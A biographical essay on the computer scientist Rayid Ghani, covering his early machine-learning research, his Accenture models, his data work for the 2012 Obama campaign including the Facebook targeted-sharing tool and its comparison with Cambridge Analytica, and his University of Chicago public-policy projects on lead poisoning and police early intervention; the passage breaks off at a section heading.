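# Rayid Ghani: A Professional Biography

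## Education and research at Accenture Technology Labs, to 2011

Rayid Ghani (born 1977) is a computer scientist who applies machine learning to public policy in areas such as public health, housing and criminal justice. He spent about ten years at Accenture Technology Labs, the research arm of the consulting firm Accenture, and left in 2011 to become chief scientist of Barack Obama's re-election campaign. From 2013 to 2019 he worked at the University of Chicago, where he founded and directed the Center for Data Science and Public Policy. He has been a professor at Carnegie Mellon University since 2019.

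In machine learning, a program finds a prediction rule from examples instead of following a rule that somebody wrote. Suppose a librarian wants to sort web pages by subject. She could write the rules by hand, word by word, or she could label a few hundred pages by subject and run an algorithm that searches for the combination of words that best reproduces her labels. The resulting rule, called a predictive model, gives each new page, person or case a score for how likely some outcome is. A model that assigns cases to categories is also called a classifier.

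In much of his research before 2011, Ghani looked for ways to avoid the work of labelling data. Data are labelled when the correct answer for each example is known. The web supplies millions of unlabelled pages, but a person has to read a page to label it.

### Education

Ghani went to school in Karachi, Pakistan, and took degrees in computer science and mathematics at the University of the South, a small liberal arts college in Tennessee. He became interested in machine learning in his third year there, according to *Analyzing Impact*, Carnegie Mellon University's alumni profile of him. He then spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon doing research with Tom Mitchell, a leading figure in the field, and returned the next summer and stayed for a master's degree. *Publications* (Ghani, 2024) lists a 2001 master's thesis but no doctoral thesis, and the profile mentions only the master's degree. He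 therefore appears to have no doctorate, which is uncommon for a professor at a research university.

### Co-training

Mitchell had worked on the shortage of labelled data himself. Blum and Mitchell, in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, started from the fact that a web page comes with two descriptions: the words on the page, and the words in the links that point to it. A page that students link to with the words "my advisor" is probably a professor's home page, whatever its own text contains. Co-training uses the two descriptions, or "views", as follows:

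1. Train one classifier on the page words and another on the link words, using the few labelled pages.
2. Run both over the unlabelled pages, and keep the labels that each assigns with most confidence.
3. Add those pages, with their new labels, to the training data.
4. Train both classifiers again and repeat.

The classifiers improve by learning from pages that are clear in one view but not in the other. The link classifier may label a page with high confidence because the link text is "my advisor", while the page is full of words that never occurred in the labelled examples. The page classifier learns those words on the next round. For this to work well, each view has to be good enough to classify pages by itself, and the two views have to be independent within a category. If the link text only repeated the page text, neither classifier would learn anything new from the other.

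Ghani and Kamal Nigam, then also at Carnegie Mellon, asked whether the benefit of co-training came from the two views or simply from having more data. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000), they compared algorithms that use a split in the features with algorithms that pool all the features. When the data had a natural and independent split, the algorithms that used it did better. When there was no natural split, they found that dividing the features into two artificial views could still beat pooling.

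The second result is more widely useful, since most data do not come already split in two. It is plausible for text because text is redundant. An article about football contains so many football words that half the vocabulary is often enough to recognise it. But the result was that an artificial split *may* help, and someone with few labelled examples has little data for checking whether a particular split does.

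### Error-correcting codes for many categories

Ghani's other early subject was sorting text into many categories. A single classifier choosing among dozens of categories makes many mistakes. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, had shown that a technique from telecommunications improves such classifiers. Engineers add redundant digits to a message so that the receiver can correct a few that noise has changed, and categories can be encoded with redundant digits in the same way.

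In a simple example, four subjects each have a five-digit code: sport 00000, politics 11100, business 00111 and arts 11011. Five simple classifiers each learn to predict one digit. The first separates politics and arts, whose codes start with 1, from sport and business, whose codes start with 0. Together, the five predictions for a new article form a string. If an article about politics produces 11110, one classifier is wrong, but the method still chooses politics because its code differs from the string in only one place, compared with two for arts, three for business and four for sport. In general, if every pair of codes differs in at least *d* places, the method can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. Longer codes allow more corrections but need more classifiers. The method also relies on the classifiers making different mistakes, because it can't correct the result if all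 five fail on the same article.

In *Using Error-Correcting Codes for Text Classification*, Ghani (2000) applied these codes to naive Bayes, a standard text classifier that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. He tried standard error-correcting codes, random codes and codes fitted to the data. On one real-world collection, the method cut classification errors by up to 66% compared with naive Bayes alone. He made the subject his master's thesis. Two later papers, in 2001 and 2002, brought his two interests together by combining labelled and unlabelled data for problems with many categories.

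Ghani also worked with Rosie Jones, another Carnegie Mellon researcher, and Dunja Mladenic to build a system that learned to write web search queries to collect documents in languages that are rare online. He and Jones later worked on information extraction, which means pulling specific facts out of text, a skill that proved useful in his next job.

### Accenture Technology Labs

Ghani gives his Accenture title as senior research scientist and director of analytics research, and the university's profile also lists the second title. The journalist Sasha Issenberg (2012), in *Project Dreamcatcher*, calls him chief scientist at Accenture. In *Business Applications of Text Mining and Machine Learning*, his colleague Chad Cumby described the group's work as a series of pilot applications built with clients in different industries.

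Working through pilots shaped what the group could publish. A client brought years of records, and the researchers could build a model on part of them and compare its predictions with what had happened in the rest. This kind of retrospective test measures accuracy on the client's past data. Finding out whether the client afterwards sold more groceries or paid fewer incorrect claims takes a trial in the running business, and companies have little reason to publish the outcome.

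In 2004 Cumby, Andrew Fano, Ghani and Marko Krema published a method for predicting what a supermarket customer would buy on the next visit. They wanted to show the predictions as a shopping list on a screen attached to the cart, so that people would forget fewer things. According to *System for Individualized Customer Interaction*, a patent text that grew out of the same project, the data covered more than 150,000 customers of a grocery store over two years. The researchers drew a sample of 2,200 regular shoppers, who had made 146,000 trips in total, and grouped the products into 551 categories such as cheddar cheese and dog food.

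They then trained a separate classifier for every pair of customer and category. The inputs for one customer's dog food classifier included the number of days since the last purchase, the day of the week, the time of day, and what had happened on the four previous trips. They trained on the first 80% of each customer's records and tested on the last 20%. In the results below, recall is the share of the categories the customer bought that were on the predicted list, and precision is the share of the predicted list that the customer bought.

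| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Same list as last trip | 26% | 26% |
| Customer's ten most frequent categories | 37% | 35% |
| Decision tree (a learned sequence of yes/no questions) | 22% | 34% |
| Top ten plus decision tree | 46% | 35% |
| Top ten plus perceptron (a learned weighted sum) | 59% | 28% |

A plain count of favourite items did better than the decision tree alone, and learning helped only as a supplement to the count. The combined method keeps the ten favourites and adds whatever else the tree predicts, so its recall could not fall. The more informative result is that precision stayed at 35%, which means the additions were about as accurate as the favourites.

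The evidence on forgotten items is weaker. The researchers had no record of what shoppers had forgotten, so they assumed a customer had forgotten an item on a trip if the customer had gone unusually long without buying it and then bought it soon afterwards. Under that assumption, the precision of the combined method rose to 38%. Nobody measured whether a reminder would have produced a sale.

The researchers used the same purchase records to score each shopper's habits. An "opportunistic index" compared the prices a customer paid with the usual price of each product. Another score compared spending before, during and after a sale, to separate people who bought more overall from those who only stocked up at the sale price. The researchers put these scores into a simulator for planning promotions, but according to the patent text, they had not yet systematically tested its formulas with real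 users.

**Products as attributes.** Categories like "orange juice" were too broad for some of these questions because they hid the differences between products, while treating each product as a unique item hid what products had in common. Ghani instead described products by their attributes. Issenberg reports his example of a one-litre plastic jug of Tropicana low-pulp orange juice with added vitamin D, which he described by brand, amount of pulp, added vitamins, size and type of bottle. A model can then estimate whether a particular shopper cares about the brand or the pulp, and so whether a sale on Tropicana would draw people away from a rival.

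Stores rarely keep their products in this form, so somebody has to extract the attributes from the descriptions. For clothing, Ghani and his colleagues gathered names and descriptions from online shops and trained an algorithm to rate each garment on eight attributes, including formality, age group and "degree of sportiness". Katharina Probst, Ghani, Fano and others later developed methods for finding attributes and their values in product descriptions using both labelled and unlabelled text. This work put ideas from his Carnegie Mellon years to commercial use. Attributes appealed to retailers partly because they give some basis for predicting sales of a shoe a store has never stocked, by comparison with similar shoes it has. In a related project, Ghani modelled the final price of eBay auctions as a basis for offering price insurance to sellers. Mother Jones' *Meet Obama's Digital Gurus*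 gives the model's accuracy as 96 percent, but doesn't define how close a prediction had to come.

The best documented of Ghani's Accenture projects, and the closest to his later work for governments, predicted errors in health insurance claims. American health insurers sometimes pay a claim wrongly and have to process it again. Auditors can catch errors before payment, but they can examine only a fraction of claims, and most random audits find nothing because only 2 to 5% of claims contain an error. In *Data Mining to Predict and Prevent Errors in Health Insurance Claims Processing* (2010), Kumar, Ghani and Mei describe a model they built to rank claims by likelihood of error, so that auditors can start with those most likely to be wrong.

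The team had about 3.5 million claims from a large insurer, 121,000 of them labeled in an earlier manual check. The insurer could audit about 200 of 5,000 claims a day, so the team judged the model by its precision at the top of the list rather than its accuracy over all claims. This precision is the share of true cases among the highest-scored cases, taking as many as the staff can handle. The team set the cut-off at the top 10%, and in the retrospective test, 92.9% of those claims were errors.

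That figure overstates how well the model would do on ordinary claims, as Kumar and colleagues pointed out. About 40% of the labelled claims were errors, because many came from disputes and recoveries where something had already gone wrong. Out of 1,000 such claims, 400 are errors, and the model's top 100 contain about 93 errors and 7 correct claims, so it flags 23% of the errors and a little over 1% of the correct claims. At those rates, in 1,000 ordinary claims with 50 errors among them, it would flag about 12 errors and 11 correct claims, and its precision would drop to roughly one half.

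So the team also gave auditors a sample of high-scoring claims that nobody had checked before. Of these, 65% were errors, against 5 to 10% for the methods then in use. This is much stronger evidence, though the sample took only three person-days to audit, which at 20 minutes to an hour per claim makes somewhere between 25 and 70 claims. Even with so few claims, a gap between 65% and 10% is hard to put down to chance. A random sample of 350 high-scoring claims would have given the hit rate to within about five percentage points, since the reliability of such an estimate depends on how many claims the auditors check and hardly at all on how many are in the pool. Kumar and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in arguing that with 3.4 million unlabelled claims no feasible sample could give a statistically reliable estimate.

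Kumar and colleagues designed the auditors' screen to look like an ordinary claim form, with the fields that contributed most to the score highlighted. Auditors could click on a field to correct the model's reasoning. The team found that a model trained on the most recent 12,000 claims had better precision than one trained on all 90,000 earlier ones, apparently because the causes of errors change over time, but it missed more errors overall. They also tried to improve the model by asking auditors about the claims with the least certain predictions, but the results were disappointing.

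The paper estimates that a typical insurer could save $15–25 million a year. This is a projection from the model's accuracy and is not based on any insurer's accounts. In 2011, the year the Obama campaign hired Ghani, Mohit Kumar and Ghani published another paper on making good use of auditors' time.

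## The 2012 Obama campaign and the dispute over its Facebook data

Ghani had already decided to leave Accenture and look for work with non-profits when the Obama campaign approached him in 2011, he told The Express Tribune in January 2013. Few non-profits had jobs for people with his skills, though companies had plenty. In Government Executive's *What the Obama Campaign's Chief Data Scientist Is Up to Now* (2013), he describes the campaign as a chance to connect what he cared about with what he was good at. Michael Slaby, who oversaw the campaign's technology, operations and analytics, hired him, and he started in July 2011, according to MIT Technology Review's *Data Won the U.S. Election. Now Can It Save the World?* (2013). According to Mother Jones, Slaby's big idea for 2012 was "micro-listening", or studying the habits and traits of individual voters. Ghani was new to politics, but he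 had spent years modelling individual shoppers, which was close to what Slaby wanted.

Dan Wagner, not Ghani, ran the analytics department. Wagner had forecast elections for the Democratic National Committee and was the campaign's chief analytics officer by June 2011. MIT Technology Review's *How Obama’s Team Used Big Data to Rally Voters* (2012) describes his staff of 54, who worked in a windowless office called the Cave and served the other departments as an "in-house consultancy". The campaign also had a separate data team. Roeder, one of its leaders, describes it in *The role of Data on the Obama Re‐Elect* (2012) as the bridge between the analysts and the organisers on the ground.

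Ghani's job as chief scientist is harder to define. He told Dawn that he mainly made sense of large amounts of data so that other people could make better decisions. One early task was to connect the campaign's separate lists of donors, volunteers, registered voters, email addresses and Facebook fans, so that a volunteer calling someone about voting would know whether that person had already donated. The University of Chicago's computer science department, which he later joined, credits him with leading the campaign's data science team. That probably overstates his formal authority, given Wagner's position. Accounts from the time connect Ghani with particular projects.

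### Five scores for each voter

Ghani helped build models that scored each voter on support for Obama, openness to persuasion, willingness to donate, willingness to volunteer, and likelihood of voting. The 2008 campaign had scored only support and likelihood of voting. A voter with a high support score and a low voting score needed a reminder to vote, while a caller's arguments were more useful with someone undecided and persuadable.

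Roeder describes such a model as an opinion poll extrapolated to individuals. The campaign surveyed thousands of voters, used them as the labelled data, and scored everyone else with the resulting model.

The campaign needed a different method to measure persuadability, because a survey measures current opinion but can't show whether a phone call would change it. A support score of 50 could belong to someone torn between the parties or to someone the campaign knew very little about. In February 2012, according to Pacific Standard's *Obama’s Not-So-Big Data*, the campaign ran an experiment in which it randomly assigned voters to two groups, made about 300,000 calls to one of them, and polled about 20,000 people two days later. Those in the group that received calls were about four points more likely to support Obama. The analysts then looked at what kinds of people had shifted and built a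 model to score other voters on how likely they were to shift too.

Ghani told Dawn that the campaign did not have data on people's cars or magazines, and that such data was not very useful anyway. Roeder lists consumer data vendors among the campaign's sources, which casts some doubt on the first claim. The second has better support. The political scientist Eitan Hersh found that consumer details such as owning a dog or playing golf explain little about a person's politics once race, income and gender are known, and Wagner also put more weight on voting history and basic demographics.

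The support scores did well in one public check. Before the polls opened in Hamilton County, Ohio, the scores for people who had voted early implied that Obama had 56.4% of those votes, and he received 56.6%. But a total can be right even when many individual predictions are wrong, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. The total also doesn't show how many of those people voted for Obama because the campaign had contacted them.

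### Project Dreamcatcher

Ghani also led Project Dreamcatcher, which analysed what voters wrote about themselves. The campaign's websites had a "share your story" form, and Issenberg reported in January 2012 that the project was meant to turn tens of thousands of these short memoirs into data for sorting the electorate. The 2008 models could predict whether a voter supported or opposed legal abortion, but only because the campaign had thought to ask about it. In a story, a voter might bring up a worry that no survey covered.

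The technical problem resembled the one Ghani had worked on at Accenture, where he turned product descriptions into attributes that a model could use. Voters' stories were harder to work with because, unlike product descriptions, they aren't written to list features. A story may mention a sick parent, a lost job and the president without making clear which of them will affect the vote.

The campaign did not publish Dreamcatcher's methods or any measure of its accuracy. Roeder describes one use of the stories, without naming the project. Stacy Lihn wrote through an online form about her baby daughter, who had a heart defect and had used up half of her lifetime insurance limit by the age of six months. Obama's health care law abolished those limits. The campaign, which had tools for searching the stories, found hers and made a video about the family. Finding stories is much less demanding than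 scoring voters, because a staff member reads the story before anyone acts on it.

### Targeted sharing

The campaign's scores were of little use for voters it couldn't reach. Ghani writes in *What can non-profits learn from social media targeting* that its contact rate was lowest among people under 30 and that it had no phone number for most of them. Many were on Facebook, but the campaign could not choose who saw its posts there. It had 25 million Facebook fans, with more in Jakarta than in any other city.

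In August 2012 the campaign released a tool that came to be called targeted sharing. It worked in this order:

1. The campaign emailed a supporter and asked for permission to use the supporter's Facebook data through its app. Facebook showed its own window in which the supporter could accept or refuse.
2. If the supporter accepted, the app read the friend list and some information about each friend.
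3. The campaign matched friends to its voter records, and its models estimated which friends were good targets for a particular request, such as registering to vote, and which were likely to respond to this supporter.
4. The app showed the supporter a short list of those friends, with their photographs, and suggested something to share with them.
5. The supporter decided whether to send it.

The third step distinguishes the tool from an ordinary "share" button. Friends in safe states could be left off the list, friends who already supported Obama could get a reminder to vote, and undecided friends could get an argument for supporting him.

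According to Ghani, over a million supporters authorised the app in three months. Half of the users who saw suggestions shared something, on average with 10 to 15 friends, and 15% of those friends clicked on it. The response from friends chosen by the model was five times higher than from friends suggested at random. Supporters were also 15–20% more likely to share when the model made the suggestions.

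The numbers below are calculated for 1,000 supporters from these figures, assuming that the 15% click rate applies to friends chosen by the model. The rate for random friends would then be 3%.

| Stage | Friends chosen by the model | Friends chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who see suggestions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Supporters who share | 500 | about 420–435 |
| Friends who receive something | 5,000–7,500 | about 4,200–6,500 |
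| Friends who click | 750–1,125 | about 125–195 |

The totals are plausible. A post-election *Time* report, which *Pacific Standard* quotes, gave figures of more than 600,000 supporters and more than five million contacts. Half a million supporters sharing with ten friends each would also come to five million contacts.

The comparisons are harder to assess. Ghani says they come from experiments, but he doesn't say how many people were in each group, how the campaign assigned them, or what counted as a response. He published the figures while selling a version of the tool, in an article that invited non-profits to join a pilot. The Week's *Your new Facebook privacy is really bumming out presidential campaigns* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that describes the fivefold difference as one between close friends and random connections. If that description is right, simply listing each supporter's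 closest friends might have achieved much of the same gain without a model of influence.

A click also doesn't show that someone voted. Ghani knew that a response rate can mislead without the right comparison, and *Obama Campaign Misjudged Mac Users Based On Orbitz's Experience* (Hill, 2013) reports an example he gave at a conference. Some of his colleagues had read that the travel site Orbitz showed Mac users more expensive hotels, so they asked Mac users for larger donations, and Mac users gave more. Ghani asked whether they had tried the same with everyone else. They hadn't, and when they did, the other donors gave more too.

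Pacific Standard reports that the campaign never ran an experiment to measure targeted sharing's effect on votes, because the tool came late and there was little time or incentive. Amelia Showalter, the campaign's director of digital analytics, said she had no idea whether targeted sharing had produced 100 extra votes or 100,000. Extrapolating from a 2010 Facebook study, the magazine estimated that five million contacts would have mobilised about 20,000 voters, or one for every 250 contacts. At that rate, the 1,000 supporters in the table would have produced 20 to 30 extra voters.

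Pacific Standard adds that social media platforms make randomised experiments difficult. That is true of a post that goes to everyone, but it is a weaker excuse here because the campaign itself chose which friends to suggest. It could have randomly left some high-scoring friends off the lists, then checked public voting records to see whether they voted less often than the others. Measuring persuasion would have been harder and required a poll, because the ballot is secret.

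### Edgeflip

In January 2013, Ghani and two other campaign members founded Edgeflip to offer targeted sharing to non-profits. Wellfound's *Edgeflip careers* lists Kit Rodolfa as a co-founder and $1.8 million in seed funding in February 2013. In an example from MIT Technology Review that year, a Red Cross supporter who shared an appeal for workers after a hurricane would see a list of young friends who lived near the damage. For an appeal for money, the list would contain older friends who lived farther away and had donated before. Slaby called targeted sharing one of the campaign's most compelling innovations.

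The product depended on Facebook letting apps read data about their users' friends. Facebook ended that access on April 30, 2015, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Is Facebook Becoming a Better Friend?*. Teddy Goff, Obama's digital director in 2012, had already said that the change would make targeted sharing "impossible", according to Political Wire's *Facebook App That Helped Obama Win Is Shutdown* (2014). Dozens of start-ups that used Facebook data closed, were sold or changed their business.

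Edgeflip apparently tried to adapt. Its Wellfound listing describes another product, SociallyMinded, which helped organisations learn what their Facebook followers cared about and send them personal messages. A copy of Ghani's online CV, *Rayid Ghani*, lists him as co-founder of an unnamed start-up with a targeted sharing product from 2013 to 2015. The company therefore probably closed, or at least lost Ghani, around the time of Facebook's change, but there seems to be no public account of how it ended.

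### The comparison with Cambridge Analytica

Targeted sharing came back into the news in March 2018, when newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook data on about 50 million people. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had collected the data through a personality quiz that he presented as academic research. About 300,000 people took the quiz, which also gathered data on their friends. Cambridge Analytica used the data to build psychological profiles, and its clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

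Conservative commentators asked why the press had praised Obama's campaign for doing the same thing. Their strongest point was that supporters could agree to share their own data, but their friends had agreed to nothing, and most would never have known. By Ghani's own account, a million authorisations gave the campaign potential access to over 200 million people, or about 200 for each person who consented, compared with about 170 for Kogan's quiz.

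Other campaign staff made the collection sound even broader. Carol Davidsen, who worked on data integration and media analytics for the campaign, said in a 2015 speech that it had been able to download "the entire social network of the US", according to the Benton Institute's *Obama Campaign’s “Targeted Share” App Also Used Facebook Data*. Reason quotes Will St. Clair, one of the people Ghani credits with building the tool, as saying that the campaign set off an alarm at Facebook. He said Facebook's engineers would sigh and let it continue as long as it stopped on November 7, the day after the election.

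Ghani responded within days in *Why what Cambridge Analytica did was Unacceptable*. He wrote that the campaign had collected the data itself, with each supporter's permission, through an app that clearly belonged to Obama for America. By his account, the campaign asked only for the information it needed, followed Facebook's rules, did not buy profile data or give it to anyone else, and did not build psychological profiles. It could not contact supporters' friends because it never had their contact details, he wrote, so it could only suggest to supporters whom they might talk to. In Cambridge Analytica's case, people had given data for research and a company had used it for politics, which Ghani called unethical and possibly illegal.

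This answer is good on the use of the data, because a message from a friend, who can decline to send it, differs from an advertisement based on a secret personality profile. It is much weaker on consent, as Ghani more or less concedes. He called Facebook's decision to end access to friends' data "a good move", because his friends should not be able to give away his data without his permission, but targeted sharing had relied on people doing that. Following the rules shows that the campaign did not cheat, but if the rules were wrong, it doesn't show that the friends were treated fairly. Ghani's statement that Facebook had no need to look the other way is also hard to reconcile with St. Clair's story, although Facebook told Snopes that Obama and his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney, had access to the same tools.

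Two fact-checking sites reached different verdicts, mainly because they checked different claims. Tobias (2018), in *Comparing Facebook data use by Obama, Cambridge Analytica*, rated as half true the television host Meghan McCain's statement that the same thing had "happened under Obama". The data were largely the same and the friends had not consented in either case, but the two operations obtained and used the data differently. Snopes rated as false the broader claim that Obama's campaigns had used the same tactics and techniques. It noted that Kogan had collected the data under false pretences and that Facebook's policy in 2012 had allowed the collection of friends' data.

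Ghani used the episode to argue for tighter rules. He wanted companies to explain in plain language what data they collect and whom they sell it to, and suggested a browser extension that would turn the window red on sites with questionable practices. He also wanted the Federal Election Commission to regulate online political advertising as it does television advertising. He was particularly concerned about "dark posts", Facebook advertisements that only the targeted users could see, so reporters could not find and check them. He thought written terms of use relied too much on the honesty of whoever held the data, and called for automated ways to enforce them.

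### How much the data work mattered

After the election, many journalists attributed Obama's victory to the data work. The Week's *How geeks re-elected the president* said that elections are now "won in computer caves", and MIT Technology Review wrote that the campaign's methods were recognised as potentially decisive. Romney's data science unit was less than a tenth the size of Wagner's department, and Ghani told the conference audience that it "wasn't a fair competition" because Obama's side had started four years earlier.

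The people who had done the work were more cautious. Pacific Standard asked several of them how much of Obama's roughly four-point margin in the national vote was due to the campaign as a whole. Wagner said it was hard to say. David Nickerson, the political scientist who directed the campaign's experiments, didn't know. Elan Kriegel, who ran analytics for the battleground states, said two points, and later added "at most". That estimate includes the effect of the advertising, field offices and volunteers as well as the data. Dan Porter, the director of statistical modelling, argued that the fair comparison is with a competent campaign that had as much money but less sophisticated analysis. By that standard, the data's contribution would be smaller still.

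If each of the 300,000 calls in the February experiment went to a different voter and raised support by four points, the calls gained about 12,000 supporters, measured two days later and nine months before the election. The experiment was more useful for showing the campaign whom to call next, but the campaign also found that the people who seemed persuadable in March were not the same as those in September. The estimate for targeted sharing is 20,000 voters. Obama won nationally by five million votes, but margins in swing states are a better comparison because the tool was aimed at them. The closest state he won was Florida, by about 74,000 votes, and he would have won the election without Florida.

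Hersh, who wrote a book on the Obama campaign's targeting, told Tobias that neither the Obama campaign's approach nor Cambridge Analytica's was very effective at persuading people to vote. Roeder said Obama won because he was the better candidate.

Ghani wrote in 2018 that the Facebook tool had been useful, but that Obama would probably have won without it. He had a reason to promote the tool while he was running Edgeflip and some reason to play it down by 2018, but he had already said much the same in January 2013, the month he helped found the company. He told The Express Tribune then that this kind of technology "only helps at the margins" and cannot rescue a candidate whom voters don't like.

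## The University of Chicago and its Center for Data Science and Public Policy, 2013–2019

Ghani joined the University of Chicago in 2013, the same year he started Edgeflip. The announcement on Newswise listed him as chief data scientist of the Urban Center for Computation and Data, a group that analysed city records and built computer models of policy decisions. The center was part of the Computation Institute, which the university ran jointly with Argonne National Laboratory. Ghani also worked with the Harris School of Public Policy, which was setting up a master's degree in data and policy with the computer science department. He later taught machine learning on that degree.

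He later founded and directed the Center for Data Science and Public Policy (DSaPP). Its founding date is uncertain, but it probably existed by 2015, because a conference biography, *Rayid Ghani*, names him as its director while he was still working on Edgeflip. The biography also calls him research director and senior fellow at the Computation Institute and the Harris School. In the summer of 2018 he became a research associate professor of computer science and brought the centre into that department, according to UChicago CS. He left for Carnegie Mellon the following year.

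### Training data scientists

Ghani's first project at Chicago was the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Data Science for Social Good fellowship (DSSG), a summer programme for students. Eric Schmidt was then executive chairman of Google, and the Schmidt Family Foundation provided the initial funding. Ghani complained to MIT Technology Review that people with the right skills usually ended up at Facebook, Google or an advertising network, and he wanted to show them that governments and non-profits had equally interesting data. For the first summer, 545 people applied for about 40 places.

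The fellows are undergraduate and graduate students in subjects such as computer science, statistics and the social sciences. A government agency or non-profit brings a problem and related data, and a small team works on it for twelve weeks. The team that worked with the Charlotte police in 2015 had four fellows, with Joe Walsh as technical mentor and Lauren Haynes as project manager, according to Carton, Joseph and colleagues (2015). That team and a later one for Johnson County, Kansas, each built a model and tested it on past records, and both projects led to a paper and open-source code.

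A summer is rarely long enough to put a model into daily use, so DSaPP took over many of the projects. Walsh worked on all three projects described below, Haynes worked on two, and Adolfo De Unánue helped deploy the police system. By 2018 more than 200 students had taken part in the fellowship, which by then also ran in Portugal.

Ghani also edited a textbook for working researchers and officials, *Big Data and Social Science* (2016), with Ron Jarmin, Frauke Kreuter, Julia Lane and Ian Foster, who directed the Computation Institute. Ghani lists a second edition in 2020, for which he, Kit Rodolfa and Pedro Saleiro wrote a chapter on bias and fairness. Lane, Kreuter and Ghani also founded the Coleridge Initiative, a non-profit that trains government staff to work with confidential data.

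### Choosing whom to help

The three projects share the design of Ghani's insurance claims work at Accenture, but they rank people instead of claims. A model ranks people by risk, and staff start at the top of the list and help as many as they can. The group again measured precision at the top of the list. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) prefer this measure to overall accuracy because an agency can act on only a few cases.

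Suppose a housing agency has 1,000 tenants, 50 of whom will lose their homes next year, and enough staff to visit 40. A model that predicts that nobody will lose their home is right about 95% of tenants, but the staff can't use it to choose whom to visit. If another model ranks the tenants by risk and 20 of the top 40 are among the 50, that list has a precision of 50%. Picking 40 tenants at random would find about two. With money for another 40 visits, the agency might find only eight more of the 50, and precision over all 80 visits would fall to 35%. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) call the length of the list a political decision, since it depends on how much the agency is willing to spend.

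Precision alone doesn't tell the agency how many people it will help. That number is roughly

visits × precision × share of true cases in which a visit prevents the loss.

If visits work in a quarter of cases, the agency saves 40 × 50% × 25% = 5 homes. A retrospective test estimates only the precision, which is the 50%. Estimating how often visits work requires a field trial, and that rate may be lower for people at the top of the list than for people further down, if their problems are too severe for a visit to solve.

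### Lead poisoning in Chicago

No known treatment reverses the effects of lead on a child, yet Chicago's health department normally inspected a home only after a blood test found lead in a child living there. It couldn't inspect every home in advance, because 81% of the city's 1.2 million housing units were built before the 1978 ban on lead paint. In 2015 Eric Potash, Walsh, Ghani and others published a model to identify at-risk children earlier. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

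In *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning* (2020), Potash, Ghani and colleagues tested an updated version of the model. They trained it on data from about 195,000 children born from 2007 to 2012, with more than 1,000 inputs drawn from 2.5 million blood tests, past lead inspections, building permits and violations, property records and the census. They then scored 6,812 children born in 2013 whose families received support from a federal nutrition programme for low-income households, using only information available on January 1, 2014. Of these children, 5,549 later had blood tests, and 271 of those tested (4.9%) had a high lead level.

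For comparison, the researchers adapted a simpler statistical model from North Carolina, based on the age of the housing and the income, racial make-up and location of the neighbourhood. Among the 5% of children with the highest scores, the random forest had a precision of 15.5% and the simpler model 7.8%, or roughly 44 children with high lead levels instead of 22 in a list of about 280. Among the top 20%, the figures were 9.9% and 8.9%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The random forest was therefore useful mainly because the city could inspect so few homes. The 5% list still left out 84% of the children who turned out to have high levels.

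From October 2016 to September 2017, the health department used the predictions to offer inspections to 478 households with infants. Inspectors examined only 27 homes and found lead paint hazards in 20 of them (74%), compared with an estimated 57% for the whole group the families came from. With so few homes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 89%, so this is weak evidence that the model identified homes more likely to have hazards.

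The pilot gives no evidence that children took in less lead, since it had no control group and did not follow the children's blood levels. If 15.5% of the children in those 27 homes were going to develop a high blood lead level, that would be about four children. The benefit of repairs is also uncertain. Potash and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Cincinnati in which removing hazards did not significantly lower blood lead overall, though it did among Black children, who were at higher risk. That result gives some support to choosing homes by risk.

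By 2018 the centre was offering the predictions through a software interface for use in doctors' electronic records, and in 2020 the researchers described that work as still under way. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) describes the project as the precedent for later models that work at the level of single addresses.

### Police officers in Charlotte

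Many American police departments have an early intervention system, which flags officers who may need training or counselling before something goes wrong. The one in Charlotte, North Carolina, used fixed thresholds, such as three uses of force within 90 days, whether an officer worked nights in a high-crime area or mornings in the business district. At one point it flagged nearly two thirds of officers in a year. Slides from the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department, CMPD (2024), list other faults, including that officers could change their behaviour to avoid being flagged.

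The project grew out of the Obama administration's Police Data Initiative and almost ended at the start. *Human Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville* (Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) reports that a White House press release led officers to think the researchers would publish their home addresses. The researchers rode along on patrols and met a focus group of officers, who suggested some of the most useful predictors, such as calls to suicides.

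Carton, Helsby and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, trained a random forest to predict which officers would have an adverse incident in the next year. They counted an incident as adverse if the department's internal affairs staff had, for example, upheld a complaint, found a use of force unjustified or judged an accident preventable. The 432 inputs came from records of dispatches, arrests, traffic stops, training and second jobs, and from data on the neighbourhoods that officers patrolled. An officer's own history with internal affairs was among the strongest predictors. In the retrospective test, the model and the old system compared as follows:

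| | Old thresholds | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged | 667 | 475 |
| Flagged, with an adverse incident | 43 | 48 |
| Not flagged, with an adverse incident | 40 | 35 |
| Precision | 6% | 10% |

Carton and colleagues report this as 12% more true positives and 32% fewer false positives. The 12% amounts to five officers, so the main gain was a shorter list. Nine out of ten officers on that list still had no adverse incident during the year. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a private conversation, but much less so if it affects the officer's career. A 2017 paper by the group reported a 75% higher true-positive rate and 22% fewer false positives, according to Chicago Booth Review (2021).

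Nashville's police adopted this system first and Charlotte's followed, and by March 2018 both departments were running it on their own computers. *Deploying Machine Learning Models for Public Policy* describes how the researchers made the same code work with two different sets of records. Charlotte decided to review the highest-ranked 5% of officers on the system's list each month, with one supervisor at headquarters checking each flag before it went any further. The system showed ranks instead of scores because supervisors might have read a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance of misconduct.

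To test whether the system prevented incidents, Naveed and colleagues planned to compare officers just inside the top 5% with those just outside. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that only the first gets a review. The design is sensible, but no result seems to have appeared. Meanwhile the university licensed the technology to Benchmark Analytics, a company it partly owns. By 2021 police in cities including Dallas, San Jose and Albuquerque were using or testing the company's version.

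### Returning to jail in Johnson County

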